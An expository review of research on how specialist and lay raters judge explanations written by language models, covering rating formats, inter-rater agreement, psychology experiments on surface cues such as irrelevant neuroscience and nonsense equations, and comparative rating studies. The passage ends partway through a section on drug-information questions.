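# How Rater Expertise Affects Judgements of Explanations Written by Language Models

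## What it means to rate an explanation

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People now ask these programs for technical explanations, such as why a drug lowers blood pressure, how a bridge carries its load, or what a contract clause commits them to. Researchers and companies often judge these explanations by asking people to rate them, and many of the raters have no training in the relevant field.

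Developers use the ratings to compare models, sometimes on public leaderboards, and to train new models towards the answers that people prefer. Organisations also use them to decide where to deploy a model. In research, human ratings are common but becoming less so. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 conference papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. The share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. The share using an LLM judge, a language model that scores text in place of a human rater, rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked an LLM judge against human raters, and such a check is only as reliable as the human ratings it uses.

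In this literature, an "explanation" can be of a subject, such as why a drug works, or of an AI system's decision, such as why a bank's software refused someone a loan. Whether an explanation of the loan decision is true depends on what the software calculated. A loan officer with twenty years' experience can therefore judge whether the stated reasons are good reasons to refuse a loan, but cannot tell from the text alone whether the software used them.

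### Five qualities that come apart

An explanation is correct if its statements are true and support its conclusion. It is complete if it covers what the question requires, and clear if the intended reader can follow it easily. It is plausible if it seems true to the person reading it, and useful if it helps that person do something better, such as make a decision or solve a problem.

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form on which researchers record how they ran a rating study, separates "correctness" criteria from "goodness" criteria. A criterion concerns correctness if one can state in general what a fully correct output would be, and goodness if one can only decide which of two outputs is better. Clarity is a goodness criterion. Plausibility depends on the reader as much as on the text, so two people can disagree about it without either being wrong.

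Studies do not use terms such as "correctness" and "accuracy" consistently. *OpeNLGauge* (2025) defines the correctness of an answer "with respect to the input", so an answer that faithfully repeated an error in its source text could pass. Yang and colleagues developed a scheme of 117 categories to sort the criteria that papers reported. Anyone comparing two studies of "accuracy" has to check what question the raters answered in each.

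*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an exchange that shows the five qualities don't always occur together. A patient asked an online health service whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema. A doctor said no, explaining that the condition usually results from a collapsed lung and is treated with a tube between the ribs, which draws out the air around the lung so that it can expand again. The doctor added that lung reduction is an elective operation and does not treat acute problems. When the researchers put the same question to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, it replied in one smooth sentence that the surgery "may improve subcutaneous emphysema, but this is not guaranteed".

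That sentence sounds right largely because two conditions share a name. *Surgical Blowhole Incision for Acute Subcutaneous Emphysema* describes subcutaneous emphysema as air under the skin. Emphysema of the lung is a chronic disease that destroys lung tissue, and surgeons do treat severe cases by removing the diseased parts, according to *Several clinical interests regarding lung volume reduction surgery for severe emphysema*. A reader who half-remembers the operation will find GPT-3's answer more plausible than one who has never heard of it will.

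The hedging also makes it hard to mark the answer as flatly false. In *Urgent lung volume reduction surgery is effective for secondary pneumothorax*, Barbarossa, Van Raemdonck and colleagues (2023) report one patient with chronic lung disease and a collapsed lung whose air leak the operation stopped after another treatment had failed. So "may improve" could be true. It is still a bad answer to this patient, because it leaves an unsuitable operation open as an option and gives no cause.

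GPT-3's explanation is probably clearer than the doctor's. Its sentence is short and grammatical, while the doctor's reply has clipped phrases and terms such as "pneumothorax". But GPT-3's explanation is far from complete. It doesn't mention the cause or the usual treatment, and a patient could do little with it. A lay reader judging its correctness has to rely mostly on surface cues, which are features anyone can see without knowing the subject, such as fluency, length, formatting, a confident tone and jargon. Cruz and Lombrozo found in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* that jargon can make an explanation more satisfying while making it harder to understand.

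### Rating formats and what they lose

In the simplest format, the rater gives each explanation a number for overall quality, often from 1 to 5. This is cheap to collect, but nobody can tell from the number what the rater cared about. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tried to find out by having one group of crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, score the overall quality of texts, most of them from language models. A separate group marked whether the same texts contained any of ten kinds of error, and the researchers then estimated how far each kind lowered the overall score. Refusals to answer lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The raters may have minded factual errors little or failed to notice them, but the overall score doesn't show which.

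People also use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgement, one rater's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81% across raters. If different people score different answers, an answer's score depends partly on who rated it.

Pairwise comparison, in which the rater sees two answers and picks the better one, avoids much of this, and the raters in that study did agree more closely when they compared pairs of answers. But a preference only ranks the answers, so one wins even if both are wrong. Seeing answers side by side may also change what people attend to. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared scores given to answers on their own with scores given to answers in pairs, and found the two inconsistent in 58% of 500 comparisons.

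A third format is error marking, in which the rater records each fault in the text or answers yes or no for each type of fault. It captures only the faults the rater notices, though it looks more objective than a general score. Hosking and colleagues prompted models to answer in an assertive or a cautious tone, and marked 300 of the texts themselves for each error type. Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider when the tone was assertive.

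Raters struggle to judge each quality separately. Hosking and colleagues also included answers that a model had written to a different question. These answers deserved low marks for relevance, but their facts should have been no worse than usual. Crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in them, even though the instructions asked them to judge truth regardless of the question. The researchers suspect that a bad first impression affected the other marks. Psychologists use the term "halo effect" for this influence of one quality on the ratings of others. Written definitions do not seem to solve the problem. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, by Popp, Keck and colleagues, participants had definitions but still complained that criteria such as readability and fluency overlapped.

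Popp and colleagues also tested whether the rating format changes the result. They had people judge the same eight texts, from four models, in four ways: on a scale, in pairs, by picking the best and worst of four, and by answering yes-or-no questions. GPT-4 came first every time, but the order of the other models shifted, which could be noise because each format had five raters. The pairwise raters took 61 minutes on average and the scale raters 26. This difference is easier to believe, since eight texts make 28 pairs to compare.

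### What "expert" can mean

A specialist is a rater with training or professional experience in the subject of the explanation. Non-specialists include novices, such as first-year students who are still learning the subject, and lay raters, such as crowdworkers or members of the public, who have no training in it. The division is based on subject knowledge, which lets a physician see that GPT-3's answer concerns the wrong kind of emphysema.

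People often use "expert" to mean someone practised in rating rather than someone who knows the subject. A practised rater knows the criteria, applies the scale evenly and does not mark an explanation down for accuracy because a sentence is clumsy. Hosking and colleagues called their own error annotations "expert", and the label fits in this sense because they are machine-learning researchers who were checking news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A physician who has never filled in a rating sheet has subject knowledge but no practice in rating.

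Familiarity with the intended reader is a separate matter, and mostly affects judgements of clarity and usefulness. A nurse who talks to patients all day may be better than a surgeon at predicting which sentence will confuse them. A specialist can also fill in a missing step without noticing the gap, and so give a high clarity rating to a passage that would confuse a beginner.

When a study finds that physicians rate explanations better than crowdworkers do, subject knowledge is only one possible reason. The physicians may have had clearer instructions or more practice. The comparison also depends on the criterion, because the best judges of correctness may not be the best judges of clarity.

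### Agreement and validity

Validity is the degree to which a rating measures what people take it to measure. If scores for "accuracy" actually reflect fluency, their validity is low. To check validity, researchers need an outside standard, such as a known right answer, and often they have none. They can nearly always report inter-rater agreement, which is how closely different raters' scores for the same item match.

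The percentage of items on which two raters give the same verdict is a misleading measure of agreement because it includes agreement by chance, as Artstein and Poesio explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. If two raters each approve 95% of answers at random, they will agree on about 90.5% of them. An observed agreement of 90%, which looks excellent, would then be slightly worse than chance.

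Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement that researchers observe and $D_e$ is the disagreement they would expect if chance had produced the scores. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Krippendorff's smallest example has two raters, Meg and Owen, and ten items. Let 1 stand for "contains an error" and 0 for "no error". Meg gives a 1 to the second and ninth items only. Owen gives a 1 to the first, second, third and sixth. So both of them see an error in the second item, and neither sees one in five of the others.

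Meg and Owen differ on four items out of ten, so $D_o = 0.40$. Between them they gave fourteen 0s and six 1s. $D_e$ is the chance that two of those twenty marks, drawn at random, would differ, which is $2 \times 14 \times 6 / (20 \times 19)$, or about 0.442. Alpha is $1 - 0.400/0.442$, or about 0.095. They match on 60% of the items but do hardly better than chance, mainly because both of them write 0 most of the time. For numerical scales, Krippendorff gives a version that squares the distance between scores, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as heavily as a 1 against a 2.

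A low alpha means that either some raters are wrong or the criteria do not suit the material. A high alpha does not prove that the raters are right. Artstein and Poesio point out that two raters can share a prejudice and both be wrong.

Two raters who judge explanations only by how smoothly they read can agree perfectly, even though their verdicts carry no information about correctness. Suppose that five of ten explanations are smooth and five are clumsy, with two wrong ones in each group. Both raters will approve the smooth five and reject the clumsy five, so their alpha will be exactly 1. They will have approved half of the correct explanations (three of six) and half of the wrong ones (two of four). Non-specialists are especially prone to this because they can all see surface cues, but specialists who learned the same mistaken doctrine could agree just as perfectly.

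### The question in testable form

Whether non-specialists reward style over substance involves two questions. The first is whether surface cues affect non-specialists' scores more than specialists' scores when correctness is held fixed. The second is whether incorrect content lowers non-specialists' scores less than it lowers specialists' scores.

An experimenter could take one explanation and prepare four versions: right and plain, right and polished, wrong and plain, wrong and polished. Both groups rate them. For each group, let $C$ be the average gain in score from polish when the content stays the same, and let $K$ be the average loss in score from an error when the style stays the same. The suspicion about non-specialists is that

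$$C_{\text{non-specialist}} > C_{\text{specialist}} \quad \text{and} \quad K_{\text{non-specialist}} < K_{\text{specialist}}$$

Either half could hold without the other. Specialists might enjoy polish as much as anyone and still catch the errors.

An average score doesn't isolate how well a rater tells correct explanations from incorrect ones (sensitivity), because it also reflects the rater's general tendency to approve (leniency). If specialists give correct explanations a 3 and incorrect ones a 2, while non-specialists give them a 5 and a 4, the specialists are harsher but no more sensitive, because both groups rate incorrect explanations one point lower. If the non-specialists instead gave both a 5, their scores would show no sensitivity.

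Correctness has to be held fixed because style and truth are related in ordinary model output. When Hosking and colleagues checked texts for factual errors themselves, they found fewer in those with more complex language. They also found fewer in the cautious texts, apparently because those were shorter and made fewer claims that could be false. A lay rater who trusted complex language in that sample would have been right more often than not, without needing to understand the subject.

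## Psychological experiments on explanations people cannot check

Years before people asked language models for explanations, psychologists ran experiments similar to this four-version design, using short texts written by people. Deena Weisberg and colleagues published the best-known example, *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, in 2008. Participants read a description of a psychological finding and then an explanation of it. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while bad ones only restated it. Some explanations of each kind also included a remark about the brain that was irrelevant to the reasoning. Participants rated how satisfying each explanation was, from −3 to +3.

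One of the eighteen findings was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. The extra remark mentioned brain scans and a frontal-lobe circuit involved in self-knowledge, which sounds informative but doesn't help explain why people make the error.

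### Irrelevant neuroscience

Weisberg and colleagues tested 81 lay adults, 22 students on a cognitive neuroscience course and 48 neuroscience specialists, according to Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*. All three groups preferred the good explanations. Adding the brain remark raised the ratings of bad explanations among the lay adults and the students, but not among the specialists, who found good explanations less satisfying with the remark. Taking a course in the subject didn't prevent the effect in the students, though 22 people is a small group to conclude much from.

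The effect also appears when people choose between two explanations. *Idea Technology and Ideology* summarises a later series of experiments from Weisberg's group in which participants compared a good explanation with a bad one. They usually picked the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. So pairwise comparison doesn't remove the influence of a surface cue that only one of the explanations has.

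Väth and colleagues ran their own version online. They analysed ratings from 430 people, most of whom rated four explanations each, and sorted the raters into six levels of expertise, from no high-school diploma to an academic post in neuroscience or a related field. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise, as in 2008. But the specialists were no better than anyone else at telling good explanations from bad ones. The study therefore supports the suspicion that surface cues affect non-specialists more, but does not clearly support the suspicion that bad content lowers their ratings less.

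The second result may be due to the kind of fault the researchers used. Anyone can catch a circular explanation by comparing it with the finding it is meant to explain, and knowing neuroscience hardly helps. A false claim about the frontal lobe would have been a fairer test of subject knowledge. The six-level scale also doesn't separate general education from knowledge of neuroscience.

The quality of the explanation mattered surprisingly little. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, and some experienced academics gave a 2 or a 3 to mere restatements. Specialists can do better. In a 2019 study cited by Väth and colleagues, they gave good explanations an average of 1.53 and bad ones −0.66.

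In their results, ratings also varied about as much between the eighteen findings people read about as between good and bad explanations. In a separate classroom exercise, Väth and colleagues had 887 biology and biochemistry students rate explanations of the curse of knowledge, in sessions between 2008 and 2022. Adding an irrelevant remark about the brain lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 on a scale from −2 to +2. The results differed a good deal from year to year, and the overall pattern settled only after about 400 students. The results of a study that uses one or two explanations may therefore depend as much on those texts as on the people who rated them.

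A meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) cited by Väth and colleagues covered 60 experiments from 28 publications and found that neuroscience raised laypeople's ratings modestly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect was stronger when people rated their satisfaction or their own understanding than when they said whether they agreed with the text. Brain images seem to have less effect than written neuroscience. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people, in which a brain image had little or no influence on how credible people found the accompanying text.

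### Detail from a more basic science

In 2015, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues studied why mentioning the brain makes an explanation more satisfying. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* compared explanations with no neuroscience, with irrelevant neuroscience, and with irrelevant neuroscience plus a brain image. The irrelevant neuroscience text raised ratings, and adding the image did not raise them further. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues concluded that the effect was specific to neuroscience and that the field's prestige could not easily account for it. They suggested that laypeople believe the brain is the best explanation of anything mental.

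Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor proposed a broader account in 2016. In the University of Pennsylvania news article *People Prefer Explanations That Refer to a More Fundamental Science*, Ammerman reports their finding that people prefer explanations with information from a more basic field, even when it is irrelevant. People would prefer a biology explanation that mentions chemistry, much as they prefer a psychology explanation that mentions the brain.

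This broader effect has not replicated well. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, could not reproduce it in three preregistered online experiments with similar and sometimes identical materials. They suggest that the effect may be weaker than people thought or may be changing over time. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists another failed replication, from a student project. That result carries less weight because the project did not clearly detect even the difference between good and bad explanations, which was large in the original study.

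Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor also asked whether general scientific training is enough to protect people from the appeal of irrelevant detail. For *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), they recruited 580 people with graduate training in philosophy or one of six sciences. Irrelevant detail still attracted scientists when the explanation came from outside their own field. If this holds up, a chemist who rates a psychology explanation should count as a non-specialist.

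Neuroscience is one of many features that can make an explanation more appealing without making it better. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, also from Weisberg's group, reviews evidence that people prefer explanations that are longer, include more causes, or attach an empty label to the phenomenon. Language models can easily write explanations with all of these features.

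### A meaningless equation

Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that his new colleagues were too easily impressed by mathematics. For *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he recruited 200 people online who reported a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. Each read two abstracts from well-cited papers, one on food-sharing among foragers and one on how a criminal record affects job prospects, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson had picked one of the two abstracts at random and added a sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The sentence contained a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation whose symbols referred to nothing in the abstract.

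The abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on average. The gain was 6.6 points among the 84 people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences, and 13.9 among the 31 with other degrees, such as education. The equation made no detectable difference (−1.3) among the 69 with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. Eriksson also counts medicine among the unaffected fields, but the evidence for this is weak. Only 16 participants had medical degrees, and their average gain of 3.0 points has a standard error of 4, so the equation may have raised their ratings as much as it did those of the humanities and social science graduates.

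Experience reading research did not reduce the equation's effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than a hundred research reports as among those who had read between ten and a hundred.

Both abstracts came from the social sciences, so anyone in the sample who knew the subject was probably in the group that was impressed by the equation. The mathematicians and engineers presumably knew less about foragers or prisons, but could see that the equation served no purpose. Their knowledge of mathematics, rather than of the subject, may have protected them, though Eriksson points out that people with these degrees may differ in some way other than mathematical training. A technical explanation that combines fields, such as medicine and statistics, may therefore need more than one specialist to judge it.

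### The Dr. Fox lecture

Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly (1973) staged the most famous case of professionals being misled by a speaker's style. They hired a distinguished-looking actor, gave him a false biography and the name Dr. Fox, and had him lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* (Armstrong, 1980) describes an hour of double talk, contradictions and irrelevant jokes, followed by half an hour of discussion. A total of 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, educators and administrators attended over three occasions. In questionnaires, they said the lecture was clear and stimulating, and none realised that it was nonsense.

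The study is much weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. There was no comparison lecture, either with real content or with a dull speaker, so nobody can tell how much of the approval came from the lecturer's manner. The listeners were professionals but not specialists in game theory, and they had heard that he was an authority. The study is often cited as proof that people can believe they have learned from nonsense, but nobody asked the listeners how much they had learned, or tested them. Ware, who co-wrote the study, acknowledged this a year later in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (Ware and Williams, 1974).

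In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, Peer and Babad (2014) showed the original film to several groups of students and asked whether they had learned anything from it. The students gave the same high ratings and had enjoyed the lecture, but they did not believe they had learned from it. So a high satisfaction rating may reflect only enjoyment, and a more specific question can get a more sensible answer from the same person.

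In an experiment, Ware and Williams filmed the same actor giving six versions of a lecture on the biochemistry of memory. The versions contained 26, 14 or 4 substantive points, each with a lively and a flat delivery. Stories, previews of later material and circular discussion replaced the missing points. Each of 207 students watched one version, rated it, and took a 26-question test.

| Delivery | Measure | 26 points of substance | 14 points | 4 points |
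|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lively | Satisfaction | 58.0 | 59.1 | 53.9 |
| Lively | Test score | 12.5 | 10.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat | Satisfaction | 48.7 | 35.5 | 34.4 |
| Flat | Test score | 9.5 | 7.7 | 8.4 |

When the delivery was lively, ratings hardly depended on how much the lecture contained, and the small differences in the top row could be chance. When the delivery was flat, the lecture with the most content scored well above the other two. A lively manner seems to have hidden a difference that students could otherwise detect. Knight (1977), in *The Dr. Fox Effect*, reports that Williams and Ware found the same pattern in 1976, in an experiment where some students knew beforehand that they would be tested.

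But the test scores weaken the case that the students were fooled. Students who watched the lively lectures also did better on the test, however much content the lectures covered. The average score was 9.5 both for the lively lecture that covered 4 points and for the flat lecture that covered 26. Perhaps students paid more attention to the lively speaker, or tried harder on the test afterwards. Either way, liveliness was a fairly good guide to which lecture would lead to better scores.

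None of these studies tested people in their own field, but Armstrong did, on a small scale. He rewrote the concluding sections of four management papers to be easier or harder to read, trying to keep the content the same. He then asked 32 management academics, most of whom had refereed for journals, to rate the competence of the research from 1 to 7. The easy versions scored lower than the originals for all four papers, by between 0.1 and 1.7 points. Armstrong also made an extra-difficult version of two of the papers, and both scored slightly below the originals. With four passages and 32 raters, this is only suggestive evidence that style also influences specialists. It is also a reason to be careful with the word "polish", since the more readable text scored lower here.

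### The feeling of understanding

People are poor judges of how well they understand an explanation. Rozenblit and Keil named this the "illusion of explanatory depth" in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). In their experiments, people rated how well they understood everyday devices, such as a zip or a flush toilet, then lowered their ratings after trying to write out step by step how some of them work. The illusion was much stronger for explanations of how things work than for facts, procedures or stories. People can check whether they know a country's capital by trying to recall it, but a vague sense of how a lock works feels like understanding until they try to explain it.

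Raters can score an explanation without having to explain anything themselves. Style can also directly strengthen the illusion of understanding. Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah found in 2014 that irrelevant neuroscience made people believe they better understood the mechanism behind a finding, but did not help them spot a flaw in the study. A high score for "this helped me understand" may reflect this feeling of understanding.

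Experts can also overestimate their knowledge of their own field, according to work cited by Väth and colleagues. This is a different problem from their difficulty in seeing what learners find hard. It is unclear how much people change their judgements once they realise they understand less than they thought. One influential study found that asking people to explain how a policy works made their political views more moderate, but *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports three preregistered failures to replicate this. Asking a rater to explain an answer back may reveal that they haven't understood it, but they won't necessarily lower their score.

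### Bias or reasonable inference

These experiments can be read as showing that reliance on surface cues is a bias. The brain remark, the equation and the jokes did not affect the quality of the content, and people with relevant expertise ignored them or rated the texts lower for including them. Participants could also have seen from the text in front of them that the equation's symbols matched nothing in the abstract, but many apparently did not look.

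The other reading is that people were making a sensible guess. Outside the laboratory, an author who mentions brain scans has often looked at more evidence than one who doesn't, and a paper that includes a mathematical model has often taken more work. It is reasonable for readers who can't judge the content directly to use such cues. The experimenters removed the usual link between the cues and quality without telling participants. Hosking and colleagues found that texts with more complex language contained fewer factual errors, which suggests that such links can exist in the output of language models too.

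A small model makes the second reading precise. Let $q$ be the true quality of an explanation and $s$ its style, both measured in standard deviations from the average, so that each has variance 1. Suppose they correlate at $r = 0.6$. The rater sees the style perfectly but sees the quality only through a blur, as $x = q + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance $v$. A specialist has little noise ($v = 0.25$) and a non-specialist has a lot ($v = 4$). The estimate of quality with the smallest average squared error is

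$$\hat{q} = w_x x + w_s s, \qquad w_x = \frac{1 - r^2}{1 - r^2 + v}, \qquad w_s = \frac{r v}{1 - r^2 + v}$$

For the specialist, the weight on content is $0.64/0.89 = 0.72$ and the weight on style is $0.15/0.89 = 0.17$. For the non-specialist, the weight on content is $0.64/4.64 = 0.14$ and the weight on style is $2.4/4.64 = 0.52$. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation or the noise for real raters. But whatever the exact values, the person who understands less should rely more on style, as long as good style goes with good content to some extent.

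So a reasonable non-specialist would raise their ratings more for polish and lower them less for errors than a specialist would. People take this pattern as a sign of bias. To show bias, an experiment would have to show that raters give style more weight than it deserves. That requires knowing how well style tracks quality in the material they normally read, which none of these experiments measured.

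The model also predicts that style will slightly affect specialists' judgements. This fits Armstrong's management academics but not Weisberg's neuroscientists, who rated good explanations lower when these included the irrelevant remark about the brain. The neuroscientists probably saw the irrelevance as a fault in the content. The model cannot represent this because it treats style and content as separate.

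Suppose a text generator makes every answer highly polished, with $s = 2$, regardless of content. Style alone then adds about 0.34 to a specialist's estimate and 1.03 to a non-specialist's. If an answer's content is one standard deviation below average and each rater reads it without error, the specialist's estimate is $-0.72 + 0.34 = -0.38$, which is correctly below average. The non-specialist's estimate is $-0.14 + 1.03 \approx 0.90$ (calculated before rounding the terms), so the non-specialist judges the answer to be rather good.

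If every answer has the same polish, the boost is the same for all of them and does not change their order. It makes raters more lenient, and it matters mostly when they compare the polished answers with plainer ones by human authors. But the non-specialist has also lost a useful clue. The correlation between a rater's estimates and true quality measures this loss, if quality still varies as much as before and raters keep their old weights:

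| Relation of polish to quality | Specialist | Non-specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Polish tracks quality ($r = 0.6$) | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Every answer is equally polished | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Polish varies but is unrelated to quality | 0.88 | 0.23 |

The second row also gives the accuracy of raters who ignore style. Telling non-specialists to disregard style would therefore lower their accuracy from 0.67 to 0.45 where style is informative, and would raise it, from 0.23 to 0.45, only where style is no longer informative. Overconfidence also lowers accuracy. A non-specialist who trusts their own reading as much as a specialist would, and so uses the specialist's weights, drops from 0.67 to 0.49 even while polish still tracks quality.

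The last row of the table is the worrying one for comparisons between language models. In this set of answers, some models write more smoothly than others without being more accurate. The specialist's ratings reflect quality almost as well as before, but the non-specialist's ratings lose most of their connection with it, even though the non-specialist is judging in the same way that worked earlier.

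## Studies in which specialists and non-specialists rate the same answers

Ratings of ordinary model output can show whether specialists and non-specialists judge the same answers differently, and which answers they disagree about. These ratings cannot separate the effect of polish from the effect of errors, which the four-version design would do.

### Explanations of automated decisions

Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, came close to testing the suspicion about non-specialists directly. They used a system that answers people's questions about automated decisions on loans and diabetes risk, building its answers from fixed templates. For 20 of its exchanges with users, they gave an OpenAI GPT model the same question and information and told it to add nothing of its own. Each question then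 had a dry answer from the template and a fluent one from GPT.

The exchanges covered four kinds of explanation, with five of each. A feature-importance explanation shows how much each fact about a person pushed the decision one way or the other. A counterfactual describes a small change that would have altered the decision. The other two kinds were comparisons to similar cases and arguments from an outside text.

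Nine AI researchers and practitioners and eleven laypeople from the researchers' own networks rated both answers from 1 to 5. The instructions told them to use only the information on the page and to count anything beyond it as incorrect, however plausible. So a careful layperson had what they needed to check an answer. The specialists worked in AI, not lending or medicine, so their advantage was knowing how such explanations work.

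| Average rating | Specialists: template | Specialists: GPT | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.50 | 4.57 | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Correctness, feature importance only | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |
| Correctness, counterfactuals only | 4.49 | 3.68 | 3.17 | 3.77 |
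| Correctness, similar cases only | 4.60 | 4.20 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
| Correctness, outside arguments only | 4.52 | 4.60 | 4.09 | 4.29 |

Both groups found GPT's answers more coherent, plausible and useful than the templates. The specialists rated the templates much higher on factual correctness, while the laypeople rated GPT's answers slightly higher. The laypeople's difference of 0.20 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42), so their ratings do not clearly show a difference in accuracy. The paper's abstract nevertheless presents the result as a reversal.

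The two groups gave GPT almost the same score for correctness, 3.82 and 3.79, so the laypeople do not seem to have overrated it. But they scored the templates nearly a full point lower than the specialists did. Feustel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the templates were technical and less polished. The laypeople seem to have marked accurate text down for being dry, which would be a halo effect that lowers scores for plain writing more than it raises scores for fluent errors.

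Feature importance is the exception. GPT worked from a text description of a bar chart whose designers had flipped the axis so that positive bars always pointed towards a good outcome. The prompt explained this, but GPT sometimes followed the usual convention and read the bars backwards. Specialists rated these answers 2.35 for correctness, while laypeople rated them 3.29. Laypeople scored GPT below the templates here, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.093), and they still preferred GPT's answers when asked to choose.

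These bad answers also counted for less in the specialists' average, because they made up 16% of the specialists' ratings (20 of 125) and 25% of the laypeople's (35 of 140). If all four kinds of explanation counted equally, the specialists' average for GPT would be 3.71. That is still close to the laypeople's 3.79, but only because the specialists rated feature importance lower than the laypeople did and two of the other three kinds higher.

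The data are limited because technical faults hid the charts from some participants and lost some ratings. As a result, only three specialists and four laypeople rated all 20 exchanges, and extra raters filled the gaps. The significance tests treat the ratings as independent even though a few people gave many of them, so the p-values are smaller than they should be.

Raters in both groups barely agreed on correctness. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.02 for the specialists and 0.04 for the laypeople, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for coherence. Feustel and colleagues calculated these figures from the three most consistent raters in each group, which should have raised them. So the specialists thought GPT was less accurate on average but didn't agree on which answers were inaccurate. Their alpha for correctness rose to 0.30 on feature importance, the one kind where GPT made a recognisable mistake.

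### Dietitians, psychologists and lay users

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, compared specialists with lay users indirectly, by measuring each group's agreement with an LLM judge. They wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo answer each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists picked the better answer to each question in their own field. Ten lay users per field, recruited online, and GPT-4, acting as the judge, did the same.

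The judge agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, but with lay users 80% of the time in both fields. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. When Szymanski and colleagues told the judge to act as an expert in the field, its agreement with the specialists rose by four points and its agreement with lay users fell by four.

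Szymanski and colleagues suggest that developers train models mostly on lay people's preferences, which would make the judge more likely to favour answers that lay people prefer. That may well be right, but it doesn't show that the lay users chose worse answers, because nobody had established which answer in each pair was better. The paper also does not report how often lay users agreed with specialists.

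The published figures show only that the dietitians and lay users agreed with each other on between 44% and 84% of choices. The dietitians disagreed with the judge on 36% of choices and the lay users on 20%. The two groups agreed on 84% if the lay users disagreed with the judge only where the dietitians also did, and on 44% if the groups never disagreed with it on the same choice. The upper figure is higher than the 75% at which dietitians agreed among themselves.

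The sample of answers was also small. Every figure for the judge's overall agreement is a multiple of 4%, which is consistent with counting each of the 25 pairs once. If so, the gap between lay users and specialists is four pairs in dietetics and five in mental health. The paper reports p < 0.0001 for the difference, which seems to require counting each person's choices as separate evidence.

The specialists' written reasons give a better idea of what they knew that lay users might not. One dietitian objected to a misleading claim about carbohydrates and risk, and another to an answer that played down the dangers of a ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes. A psychologist called one answer "Like harmful, bad" because it told someone what condition they probably had from a couple of vague symptoms.

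But many of the reasons had little to do with correctness. The specialists liked short answers, a warm tone and advice to see a professional, while the judge often favoured the more detailed answer. A lay user who also preferred more detail would have disagreed with the psychologists about how to write to a patient, but not necessarily about the facts. On questions about accuracy alone, the judge agreed with the psychologists 80% of the time and with the dietitians 56% of the time, though each figure comes from only about ten pairs.

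### When non-specialists reject the model's answer

Non-specialists do not always favour the model. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) took 70 real questions that clinicians, nearly all physicians, had sent to a drug information centre at a German university hospital, and put them to ChatGPT 3.5 in German. Three doctors compared its answers with the centre's. The "beginner" had one year of professional experience, the "advanced" evaluator four, and the "expert", a specialist in clinical pharmacology, 23.

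| | Beginner | Advanced | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the physicians' answer | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Found an error in the chatbot's answer | 45.7% | 32.9% | 55.7% |
| Found an error in the physicians' answer | 5.7% | 7.1% | 17.1% |

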